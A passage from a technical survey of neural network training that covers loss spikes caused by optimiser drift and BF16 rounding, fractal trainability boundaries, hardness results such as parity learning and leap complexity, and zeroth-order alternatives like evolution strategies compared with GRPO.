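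They produced such failures in models with 404 million weights, trained on 96 billion tokens. That is about twelve times the amount of text that makes the best use of computation for a model this size, though developers now often train for even longer. In one pair of runs with different learning rates, the losses were nearly identical for most of training before the run with the higher rate failed.

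Adam causes the average score to drift. The slope of the loss with respect to score i is pᵢ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for every other token, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives token i. These slopes add up to zero. Plain SGD moves the scores in proportion to the slopes, so the average score does not change. Adam's first step ignores the sizes of the slopes. With a vocabulary of three tokens and slopes of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it moves one score up and the other two down by the same amount, so the average falls. Such shifts can build up over many steps.

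The drift would still do no harm in exact arithmetic, but developers do most of their calculations in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are less than 0.01 apart, so scores of 1.3 and 1.0 stay distinct. Between 128 and 256, the spacing is 1. If both scores drift up by 200, BF16 rounds 201.3 and 201.0 to the same number, losing the information that one token was 35% more likely than the other. The 32-bit format FP32 has a spacing of about 0.00002 in that range.

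To test whether rounding causes training to fail, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights and changed only the precision of the output layer. Runs that used BF16 throughout the layer, including for the stored weights, failed first. Runs that stored the weights in FP32 but calculated in BF16, the usual practice, failed later. Runs that used FP32 throughout the layer stayed stable with all five seeds, although their scores had grown too. Rounding error also rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. This is strong evidence that, in these models, the drift makes training fail only in combination with rounding.

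Calculating the output layer in FP32 is expensive, because it is one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model. A cheaper remedy is z-loss, which PaLM's developers introduced when they saw the output scores growing. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (log Z)²

Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises log Z by 100. If log Z starts near zero and λ has its usual value of 0.0001, the penalty rises from about 0 to 1, which is large compared with a language model's loss of 2 or 3. Training therefore keeps the scores near zero. A third remedy, μ-centering, subtracts the average of the output layer's weight vectors after every step.

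Chen and colleagues propose a fourth remedy: training the output layer by SGD with momentum and the rest of the model by AdamW. SGD keeps the zero sum, which removes the cause of the drift. They compared the remedies at seven learning rates, with the same tuning effort for each. With a higher β₁ in the output layer, AdamW nearly matched the new method's loss. At the highest learning rate, however, every AdamW version failed, even with z-loss or μ-centering, while the version with SGD stayed stable. All the remedies that worked kept the rounding error small.

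This result is surprising because, in earlier comparisons of optimisers, the output layer was where SGD most needed to be replaced by Adam. Adam takes larger steps for rare tokens, which speeds up learning, but this unequal treatment also breaks the zero sum. Chen and colleagues gave the output layer its own learning rate and a high momentum of 0.99, which may explain how SGD kept up with Adam.

It is less clear how much of this applies to the largest models. Chen and colleagues used models with at most 1.4 billion weights, raised the learning rates to provoke failures, and left out weight decay in the time-bomb experiments, although it delays such failures. They acknowledge that natural spikes in larger models may behave differently. K2-Horizon's models used weight decay, and most of their spikes were short. Chen and colleagues found a different remedy for short spikes, which largely disappeared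 in five pairs of otherwise identical runs when the normalisation layers could learn their own scale factors.

### The border between settings that train and settings that diverge

High learning rates cause trouble in all these accounts, so it would help to know exactly where the safe range ends. For a convex bowl, it ends at a single value set by the curvature, but the boundary for neural networks can be far more complicated.

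Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, repeatedly trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units from the same starting weights, changing only the learning rates of its two layers. Each map of the results covers about 17 million pairs of learning rates. The border between runs that converge and runs that diverge is a fractal, and enlarging it reveals new structure across more than ten orders of magnitude. This was true in all six versions of the experiment, including one with mini-batches and one with a single training example. Kolen and Pollack had earlier mapped a similar border among starting weights.

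*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) found the same kind of border for a transformer with 95,973 weights, trained with Adam to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The patterns persisted down to differences of about 10⁻¹¹ in the learning rates. But a run counted as a failure unless its loss fell below 40% of its initial value, so some failures may have been runs that learned slowly.

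Non-convexity seems to be the reason for the intricate border. In *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, Liu (2024) ran gradient descent on a bowl with ripples,

f(x) = x² + ε · cos(2πx/λ),

where ε is the height of the ripples and λ is their length. The function is convex as long as ε/λ² is below 1/(2π²), or about 0.05. Liu found a simple border below roughly that value and a fractal one above it. On a rippled surface, a slightly longer step can land where the slope is very different, which changes all the steps that follow. Gradient descent on a convex bowl has no such sensitivity, so the critics were right to connect non-convexity with unpredictable training, at least at the edge.

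The fractal detail hardly matters far from the edge of instability. Torkamandi's map contains a stable region where neighbouring settings all work, and a developer comparing learning rates that differ by a factor of two will never notice structure at the eleventh decimal place. However, Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings typically lie near the edge. Someone choosing a learning rate there needs to know how wide the zone of mixed results is and whether it widens as networks grow. The maps do not show this because each covers one tiny network.

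These tests also cover a fixed number of steps, as few as 500 in Sohl-Dickstein's case. Chen and colleagues found "time-bomb" spikes, where a learning rate that is safe for most of a run fails later. A short test can therefore put the border between safe and unsafe learning rates in the wrong place for a long run.

### What developers of the largest models report

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, mostly with the Muon optimizer, and reports "notable instability challenges". Rollbacks helped for a while, but the loss spikes came back. They always occurred with extremely large values (outliers) in the expert layers, and the router seemed to make the outliers worse.

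The developers found two remedies. The first, anticipatory routing, uses a slightly older copy of the weights to choose the experts for each token. A sudden change in the weights then cannot immediately change which experts the tokens go to, which interrupts the feedback loop between the router and the outliers. Anticipatory routing adds about 20% to the training time while it is on, so the system turns it on only after a spike and later turns it off.

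The second remedy limits the values directly. Each unit in the expert layers multiplies two numbers that it computes from the same input, so if both grow tenfold, their product grows a hundredfold. DeepSeek's developers kept one of the numbers between −10 and 10 and capped the other at 10. They report that both remedies work without making the model worse, but that there is still no full theoretical explanation.

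Another report on a mixture-of-experts model, *InfiX-V1* (2026), traces most of its loss spikes to low numerical precision and to outliers. Calculating the tokens' position information in BF16 caused noticeably more spikes early in training. Rounding could also make two experts' scores equal and so send a token to the wrong one. A BF16 counter that goes up by one at a time gets stuck at 256, because the next number BF16 can represent is 258. The developers started limiting outliers only after spikes had appeared. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of a run without the limit. The report is independent evidence from a large model that rounding matters, though mostly outside the output layer.

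*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot and unrelated to K2-Horizon, reports training a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens "with zero loss spike". Its developers credit MuonClip, a version of Muon that also shrinks the query and key weights when attention scores grow too large. The model has almost three times as many weights as K2-Horizon's largest and saw about the same amount of text, so size alone does not make spikes inevitable. Muon alone does not prevent them either, since DeepSeek-V4 used it and still had spikes.

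The comparison is rough because the reports may define a spike differently. K2-Horizon's detector picks up single-step jumps, which are easy to miss on an ordinary loss plot.

Instability has not stopped developers from building larger models. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Moonshot's newest model has 3 trillion weights. But these reports suggest that scale has changed how training is unreliable more than it has made training reliable. Kolen and Pollack's networks sometimes failed to learn a task at all, whereas today's developers can predict the final loss quite well but may have to rescue a run dozens of times to reach it. New designs also add new sources of instability. PaLM and OPT had no routers to destabilise, and neither z-loss nor query-key normalisation acts on the expert layers, where DeepSeek's spikes began.

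## Problems that gradient training cannot learn efficiently

A network can train stably to the end and still learn nothing. The critics' most theoretical objection is that some problems could be solved by a network with the right weights, but finding those weights takes far too long.

### Fitting three threshold units

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. All three units are threshold units, which output one of two values depending on whether their weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given list of examples with binary inputs is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size, and most researchers believe that none exists.

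They proved it by translating set splitting, another NP-complete problem, into training examples. The task in set splitting is to divide objects into two groups so that no set on a given list falls entirely within one group. Suppose there are three objects and the list contains {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Each object becomes a negative example (100, 010 and 001), each listed set becomes a positive one (110 and 011), and 000 is also positive.

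Each hidden unit draws one straight boundary, and together the two boundaries must separate all the negative examples from the positive ones. A boundary that cuts off both 100 and 010 from 000 also cuts off 110, which is positive. Objects 1 and 2 therefore need different boundaries, and so do objects 2 and 3. Using one boundary for object 2 and the other for objects 1 and 3 meets both requirements, and this division is also the solution to the splitting problem. Six extra examples rule out other ways in which the output unit could combine the boundaries. Nobody knows a reliably fast way to find such a division when there are thousands of overlapping sets.

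The theorem applies to every training method, not just backpropagation. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) conclude only that the existence of suitable weights is no general reason to expect training to find them. They add that the theorem is a worst-case result and does not imply that every practical training problem is hard.

The theorem also applies only to a network fixed in advance. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network or a different encoding of the inputs might make the same examples easy. For instance, fitting a network whose output unit computes XOR can still be NP-complete, but a single threshold unit can fit the same examples in polynomial time if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. This resembles the defenders' advice to use a larger model than the task needs.

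### Parity and the uninformative gradient

The parity problem is a more serious difficulty for gradient training because a larger network does not remove it. Someone secretly picks a subset of the d input bits and labels each input by whether the number of ones in that subset is odd or even. The learner sees random labeled inputs and has to predict the labels of new inputs.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs to learn parity functions of d bits. For each parity function, some setting of the network's weights computes it exactly. But training got harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network still did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

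A case with three bits shows why. Write a zero as 1 and a one as −1, so that the label y is the product of the bits in the hidden subset. Let p be the network's output and g the slope of p with respect to one weight. For half the squared error, the average slope of the loss is

E[p·g] − E[y·g],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset.

Suppose the network is a single unit, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), and take the weight on x₁. Then g equals x₁ when at least two of the bits are 1, and zero otherwise. Averaging y·g over the eight inputs gives:

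| Hidden subset | E[y·g] |
|---|---|
| none | 0.25 |
| bit 1 | 0.5 |
| bit 2 | 0 |
| bit 3 | 0 |
| bits 1 and 2 | 0.25 |
| bits 1 and 3 | 0.25 |
| bits 2 and 3 | −0.25 |
| all three | 0 |

The squares of these numbers add up to 0.5, which is the average of g². The two are equal because any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they behave like perpendicular axes and Pythagoras's theorem applies. For any network, the squares for all 2^d subsets must add up to a fixed total, the average of g².

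With 30 bits there are about a billion subsets. If the average of g² is still 0.5, the term that depends on the subset has a typical size of about 0.00002. A mini-batch of b examples estimates this term with an error of about √(0.5/b), so the term stands out from the error only when b is around a billion, roughly one example per subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the general version of this bound for any differentiable model, so adding width or depth does not help unless it makes the slopes exponentially large.

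The task is hard because the subset is unknown. If the designer knows it, a suitable network can learn the task. Small subsets are also manageable, because there are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits out of 30, compared with about 30 million ways to choose 10. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that methods of this kind can do little better than try every subset of the right size.

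### Learning from averages

Statistical queries define "methods of this kind" precisely. A learner that uses them picks a function Φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives some number within a tolerance τ of Φ's average over the data. It never sees an individual example. Full-batch gradient descent fits this description because each component of the gradient is an average over examples, which the computer rounds.

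Michael Kearns proved that learning parities from statistical queries requires either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains this with a Pythagorean argument. The squared correlations between one query and all the parities sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can shift the answer by more than τ. For all the others, the learner may get the same answer. With a tolerance of 0.001, one query can test at most a million parities. There are about 10³⁰ parities on 100 bits, so the learner could need 10²⁴ queries.

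Yet parity is easy for a method that uses individual examples. If the input 100 has an even label, bit 1 is not in the subset. If 110 is odd, bit 2 must be in it, and if 011 is odd too, bit 3 is not. Each example is a linear equation, so ordinary elimination can find the subset from little more than d examples. Elimination fails if some labels are wrong, and researchers believe that noisy parity is hard for every method.

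SGD also looks at individual examples, a few at a time, so Kearns's theorem does not automatically apply to it. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when it does. In their model, the computer limits each slope to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of ρ. Let b be the batch size, T the number of steps and p the number of weights. SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner, up to a small loss of accuracy δ, if

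b·ρ² > C · log(T·p/δ)

for some constant C. Under this condition, the rounding is coarser than the random variation between mini-batches, so the learner can't tell a mini-batch average from the true average.

If the batch size b and gradient precision ρ satisfy b·ρ < 1/8, SGD can instead imitate any method that learns from examples. The average of a yes-or-no property over b examples is a multiple of 1/b. If the gradients are rounded more finely than that, they determine exactly how many examples in the batch have the property, and a series of such counts can isolate a single example. With ρ = 0.001, this works for batches of fewer than 125 examples, while SGD becomes limited to statistical queries only at batch sizes somewhere in the millions, if C is about 1. What SGD can do at batch sizes in between is not fully known.

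The proof of the positive result uses a network built to run another algorithm, with starting weights chosen to match, so it doesn't show that small batches let an ordinary network learn parity. The networks that people actually train still can't learn parity once the hidden subset is large.

### No bad minima, but very flat saddles

One might expect bad local minima to be what stops gradient descent on parity. Furman and colleagues found a family of models, tree tensor networks, in which this explanation fails. The nodes form a tree, and each node combines the lists of numbers that it receives from its children. With two children that send u and v, the node's output number c is

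Σ W_abc · u_a · v_b, summed over a and b,

where the entries of W are the trainable weights.

Such a network can compute parity exactly. If the bit 0 is encoded as (1, 0) and the bit 1 as (0, 1), a node that outputs (u₀v₀ + u₁v₁, u₀v₁ + u₁v₀) computes XOR, and a tree of n − 1 of these nodes computes the parity of n bits. Eight bits require 7 nodes with 8 weights each. The same tree can compute the parity of any subset of the bits if some nodes are set to ignore an input. Kearns's theorem therefore applies, and gradient descent cannot efficiently learn every target these networks can represent.

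Furman and colleagues nevertheless prove that, for every such target, each local minimum of minimal norm is a global minimum with zero loss. A setting of the weights has minimal norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. In the two-weight network, weights of 2 and 0.25 give an output of 0.5 but do not have minimal norm, because two weights of about 0.71 give the same output with a smaller sum of squares. The condition is fairly mild, because training with infinitely small steps preserves it and a penalty on large weights pushes the network towards it.

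The theorem assumes that the loss is squared error averaged over all inputs and that the network can represent the target. Without the minimal-norm condition, bad local minima can exist, and Furman and colleagues construct one. Even from there, a path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising, although the loss may stay constant for a long stretch at first.

They suggest that the difficulty lies in very flat saddle points. Their example is the parity of all n bits, at the point where every weight is ½ and the network gives "odd" and "even" equal scores for every input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most

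C · r^(n/2 + 1),

where C may depend on n. In their terms, the saddle has order at least n/2. They conjecture that the true order is n − 2, which they checked numerically for 4 and 8 bits. At an ordinary saddle, such as the one in the two-weight network, the loss falls in proportion to r².

The saddle is flat because many nodes have to change together. At the saddle, every node treats zeros and ones alike, so a single unchanged node at the bottom of the tree erases the parity signal. All n/2 bottom nodes and the root must change before the loss can fall, and the first reduction in loss is a product of that many small changes. Extra layers also made the saddles of deep linear networks flatter, but here the flatness grows much faster than the depth. A tree for 1,024 bits has 10 layers and a saddle of order at least 512.

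A simplified calculation shows how much this can slow training. Suppose the loss falls as s^k along the escape path, and training starts at a distance s = 0.01. With k = 2, gradient descent with tiny steps reaches s = 1 after about 2.3 units of time. With k = 5, the most favourable value that the bound allows for eight bits, it takes about 67,000.

This account of the difficulty is plausible but not proven. Furman and colleagues don't show that training passes close to this saddle, or how long noisy SGD would stay there. Their example also has a known target, all n bits, whereas Kearns's theorem is about an unknown subset. They checked two main theorems in Lean, but not the result about the flat saddle. The first is the one about minimal-norm minima, and the second proves that every stationary point other than a global minimum leaves part of the network's capacity unused.

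The theorem about minima holds both for targets that gradient descent learns quickly and for targets that it cannot learn in any reasonable time, so the absence of bad minima cannot explain the difference. A proof that a language model's loss has no bad minima would therefore not explain why training succeeds. Real tasks must also have some structure that parity lacks.

### Targets that training can learn in stages

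Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, proposed one candidate for this structure. With bits written as 1 and −1, they compared two targets on 30-bit inputs. One was the product of ten bits, x₁x₂⋯x₁₀, which is a parity. The other was the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

which contains the same product as its last term. The same five-layer ResNet, with the same settings, made no progress on the product alone but learned the sum almost perfectly, including the last term. It picked up the terms in order, from the shortest to the longest.

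Each term makes the next one easier to learn. At the start of training, the slopes correlate noticeably with a single bit, so the network soon learns to use x₁. Once its units respond to x₁, their slopes correlate with x₁x₂, so the network only has to find one new bit.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) turned this into a measure called leap complexity. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term of the target adds, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase above has a leap of 1, and the product of ten bits has a leap of 10. For a target that depends on a fixed number of the d inputs, they conjecture that SGD needs about d^(leap − 1) steps or about d steps, whichever is larger.

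With 100 inputs, and ignoring constants and logarithms, learning the product of eight bits alone would take about 10¹⁴ steps. Adding the product of the first four bits to the target reduces the leap to 4 and the number of steps to about a million. The full staircase would take about a hundred. In the experiments, the loss stays level while the network is learning the next group of variables, then drops, so training moves from one saddle to the next. This agrees with the flat saddle in the tree networks, where escape is slower when more nodes have to change at once.

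The proof covers a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD. But the same measure, the leap, also applies to simple teacher-student networks. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* calculates that a teacher with two ReLUs has a leap of 2. The student first learns the direction midway between the two units, and only later the direction that separates them.

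Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study targets that contain products of pairs of bits, products of two such pairs, and so on up to the product of all d bits. They prove that a network whose depth grows with log d can learn these targets efficiently, while networks of fixed depth cannot even approximate them, under some conditions on their size and weights. This supports the defenders' claim that the benefits of depth justify accepting a non-convex loss, although the proof uses a special layer-by-layer training method rather than ordinary backpropagation through the whole network.

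It is less certain that real tasks look like staircases. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) gives a reason to expect some hierarchy, since physical processes build large structures from local interactions. But it warns that a deep network may be able to represent a hierarchical target and still not learn it efficiently. Testing the staircase account on language would require identifying the "terms" of a language task, and it isn't clear what they would be.

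Real data may also help in a simpler way, because their inputs are not independent fair coin tosses. Suppose each bit equals 1 three-quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, and the label is the product of four of the bits. Each of those four bits has a covariance of about 0.09 with the label, while every other bit has none. A few thousand examples are enough to detect the difference.

### Intermediate steps in the training data

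A developer can also supply the missing structure by adding intermediate results to the training examples. Suppose the hidden subset has 10 of 30 bits, and each example includes the running parity after two of those bits, after three, and so on. The first step depends on one of 435 possible pairs, and each later step adds one of at most 28 remaining bits. Checking every possibility at every step takes 631 tests, compared with about 30 million when the examples give only the final parity.

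Experiments show a similarly sharp difference. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers that learned to write out the steps computed parity perfectly at every length from 8 to 256 bits. Models trained only on the final answer reached 66% accuracy at 8 bits and did no better than guessing (50%) at greater lengths. Other models, which answered without writing any steps but had the running results as extra targets during training, solved the task with 15 of 18 seeds. A transformer of this kind can therefore hold the solution in its weights, but training on the final answer alone does not provide a signal that leads to it.

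Training can also remove the steps gradually. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps and then learn to answer without them as training shortens the chain. The final model computes a function that gradient training could not have found efficiently from the answers alone.

The steps don't have to come in the same order in every example. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned parity from examples that worked through the hidden bits in different orders. The data and training time they needed grew only roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits.

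All these experiments depend on someone who already knows the steps. Human-written text contains many worked solutions, which may partly explain why language models can learn tasks that look hard to learn from the answers alone. When the training data lacks a step, the task can become hard to learn again, as in Allen-Zhu's case of three-step reasoning without any two-step examples.

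## Whether another training method would do better at the same cost

Gaussian elimination can find a hidden parity that gradient training would never find, so gradient training is not the most effective method for every problem. For the tasks people usually give to neural networks, the main alternatives are methods that train networks without backpropagation, convex methods and, for tables of data, ensembles of decision trees. A fair comparison requires the same amount of computation and equally careful tuning for each method, but few published comparisons meet both conditions.

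### Random trials instead of gradients

Zeroth-order methods use only the value of the loss. Evolution strategies, the best-known family, add random noise to the weights, measure how the loss changes, and move the weights towards the noise that lowered it. With N trials, each run once with the noise added and once with it subtracted, the estimated gradient is

ĝ = (1/N) · Σ vᵢ · [L(w + σvᵢ) − L(w − σvᵢ)] / (2σ)

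Here vᵢ is a list of d random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each weight, and σ sets the size of the noise. The update is w ← w − η·ĝ. The network can include steps that have no useful slope, such as rounding, because the method never computes a slope.

The error of this estimate is easy to work out. If σ is small, the fraction is close to g·vᵢ, where g is the true gradient, so one trial gives the estimate (g·v)·v. Choose the axes so that g lies along the first one. The estimate is then

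|g| · (v₁², v₁v₂, v₁v₃, …, v₁v_d)

On average v₁² is 1 and the other products are 0, so the estimate is right on average. But v₁² has a variance of 2, and each of the d − 1 other products has a variance of 1. The squared length of the error is therefore (d + 1)·|g|² on average, and averaging over N independent trials divides it by N:

squared relative error = (d + 1)/N, or about d/N

In *An Educated Guess*, Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026) show that the type of noise hardly matters. Using random signs instead of normally distributed numbers gives (d − 1)/N.

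With a billion weights and 1,000 trials, the squared relative error is about a million, so the error is 1,000 times as long as the gradient. The estimate is still usable if the steps are short enough. For a model with d weights and a loss that curves equally in every direction, the best step based on N trials lowers the loss by about 1/(1 + d/N) as much as the best step with the exact gradient. When N is much smaller than d, training therefore needs about d/N times as many steps. Each step takes 2N forward passes, while a step with backpropagation takes the equivalent of three, so training takes about 2d/3 times as much computation as with backpropagation, which is no better than finite differences.

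Experiments on training from scratch agree with this arithmetic. Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, tested forward gradients, which replace the fraction above with the exact slope g·v, computed during a single forward pass. This removes the error that comes from σ but not the error of d/N. They trained a language model with 16 million weights and measured its perplexity, the exponential of the loss:

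| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 150 |
| Exact gradients for the output layer, forward gradients for the rest | 387 |
| Exact gradients for the output layer, random starting weights for the rest | 668 |
| Forward gradients throughout | 2,885 |

The second method used 35% less memory than backpropagation but took 3.2 times as long per step. It also benefited from the network's unusually large output layer, which held 80% of the weights. As the part trained with forward gradients grew, the results fell further behind those of backpropagation.

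### What EGGROLL's language model can show

Plain evolution strategies are also poorly suited to current processors. Each trial changes the weights differently, so the processor has to fetch a separate set of weights from memory for each trial. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, calculate that this allows less than one arithmetic operation per byte moved, whereas an H100 processor needs about 300 to be fully used.

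Their method, EGGROLL, uses noise with a simpler structure. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, it draws a list a of m random numbers and a list b of n, and uses the products aᵢ·bⱼ as the noise. The layer's output for an input x is then

(W + σ·a·bᵀ)·x = W·x + σ·a·(b·x)

All the trials share the same weight matrix W, and each adds only a small correction. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a trial needs 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million. Training became about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

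Such restricted noise reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, where the loss is close to linear, the restriction adds 2(m + n + 1)/N to the squared relative error of (m·n + 1)/N. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this raises the squared error by 0.098%. The main term, (m·n + 1)/N, still grows with the number of weights.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch. The model is a recurrent network with 6 layers, a width of 256 and about 4.9 million weights, and it uses only integer arithmetic. It has no activation functions because clipping numbers to the 8-bit range already makes it non-linear. Backpropagation can't train this network directly, since the slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

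The model learned to predict the next character of a text. Each step used a population of 2 to 1,048,576 altered networks, and each mini-batch had 16 text sequences. The model's best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte. The group also trained a Transformer of the same depth and width by backpropagation with SGD, and it reached 3.58.

EGGROLL's win over the Transformer was not at equal compute, because its largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The Transformer was also at a disadvantage because it was trained with SGD, which often does much worse than Adam on language models, and the two networks have different designs. Neither result is good in absolute terms. For comparison, the ordinary file compressor gzip uses about 2.9 bits per byte on a different text, a standard sample of Wikipedia.

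The experiment shows that evolution strategies can train, from random weights, a network that backpropagation cannot train directly. It also shows that extra computation can lower the loss when the amount of data per step is fixed. A population of 2 did far worse than large populations.

Scaling this up would take far more compute. A population of 1,048,576 makes 524,288 pairs, so d/N is still about 9. Matching that ratio for K2-Horizon's largest model, which has about 379 billion weights, would require a population of about 80 billion at every step. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the integer version of EGGROLL keeps just the sign of each pair's difference.

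### Why fine-tuning can escape this arithmetic

The estimate of 2d/3 is for a loss that curves equally in every direction. If the loss instead curves in only r directions and is flat in all the others, r replaces d, because noise along a flat direction does not change the loss. With r = 100, evolution strategies need about 70 times as much computation as backpropagation, however many weights the model has.

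A model that has already learned a lot from general text may be close to this situation when it learns a related task. In 2023 Malladi and colleagues gave this explanation for the success of MeZO, a zeroth-order method that fine-tunes language models with two forward passes per step.

The explanation holds only if the new task resembles what the model already does. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a model with about 2 billion weights on three language tasks using four zeroth-order methods. Most of the methods lost a lot of accuracy when the prompts did not phrase the task like the original training text. Fine-tuning with backpropagation does not require this phrasing.

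Evolution strategies have a second advantage in reinforcement learning, where backpropagation does not give an exact gradient either. The model writes a long answer and receives a single score, so training has to estimate which tokens contributed to it. The usual method for mathematics, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

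Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared the two approaches on Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They fine-tuned all the weights of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 trials per step, and evolution strategies beat reinforcement learning on all seven. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, then used the same implementation of evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO. The table shows accuracy in percent on the two models that both groups tested:

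| Model and group | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

GRPO's accuracy on the Qwen model was nearly four times as high in the second study as in the first, so the first study's baseline was probably weak, even though Qiu and colleagues had tuned it separately for each model. Abdi and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks with two models, and GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. They describe the methods as within three or four percentage points of each other, which is true of most of their results, but the gap for the Llama model on Countdown was 22 points.

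EGGROLL's advantage also depends on the comparison. Sarkar and colleagues report that a recurrent model reached 35% accuracy on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same time and hardware. Recurrent models need little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On a Transformer with 4 billion weights, EGGROLL and reinforcement learning both averaged 41.4% on five mathematics tests, up from 28.0% before fine-tuning. The group took the reinforcement learning figures from another paper.

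These methods are still improving quickly. EGGROLL runs each trial twice, once with the noise added and once with it subtracted. Kaya and Hashemi run each trial once and compare the result with the average of the other trials. In the same training time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings (9 after a correction for the number of tests) and significantly worse in none. For a model with 14 billion weights, the gain was 7.9 percentage points on a test of school mathematics. They did not compare their version with reinforcement learning.

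### Forgetting

Directions that are flat for the new task may matter for older ones. Abdi and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on Countdown and also tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With evolution strategies, accuracy on Countdown neared its maximum after about 200 steps, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable.

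After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. GRPO had left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies had changed a much larger share. The d/N formula suggests why. With 1.5 billion weights and 30 trials, the random part of each step is about 7,000 times as long as the useful part, and nothing corrects the random movement along directions that barely affect performance on Countdown.

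The study tracked only one older skill in one model, and larger populations would reduce the noise. GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, and a similar penalty might help models trained with evolution strategies keep their older skills. Still, a comparison based only on the new task would miss any loss of those skills.

### The case that these methods are underexplored

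Liu, Lang and colleagues argue that zeroth-order training is "underexplored, not underpowered". They accept that the error grows with the number of weights, but attribute this to adding noise to every weight separately. They point out that if the search stays within a subspace of r directions, the error depends on r instead of the number of weights.

A smaller subspace helps only if it contains much of the gradient. A random subspace of r directions contains on average r/d of the gradient's squared length, and this loss cancels the gain from the smaller error. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that the gradients of deep networks often have a low-rank structure, meaning that a few directions contain most of their length. A method could use this if it found those directions with little computation. They also cite experiments in which random subspaces worked well, which this simple calculation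 does not explain.

Hübotter and colleagues use the forward pass to find better directions for the noise. The gradient of a layer's weights is a combination of the inputs that the layer has received, so noise in other directions is wasted. A related method, node perturbation, adds noise to the units' outputs instead of their weights. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has to search 4,096 directions instead of 16.8 million. The advantage shrinks if the method perturbs many layers at once, or if a whole mini-batch gets only one score. Hübotter and colleagues tested their approach on multilayer and convolutional networks, so their results don't show whether it would work for large language models.

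### Learning rules that stay within a layer

Another group of methods gives each layer its own objective, so no error signal has to travel back through the whole network. In Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022), each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples, such as an image with its correct label, and weakly to false ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. The strength of a layer's response is the sum of its squared outputs.

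The largest test of this idea on images used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) reports the first successful training on ImageNet with a Forward-Forward method, reaching 51.6% accuracy. AlexNet, which made backpropagation popular for images in 2012, reached about 59%.

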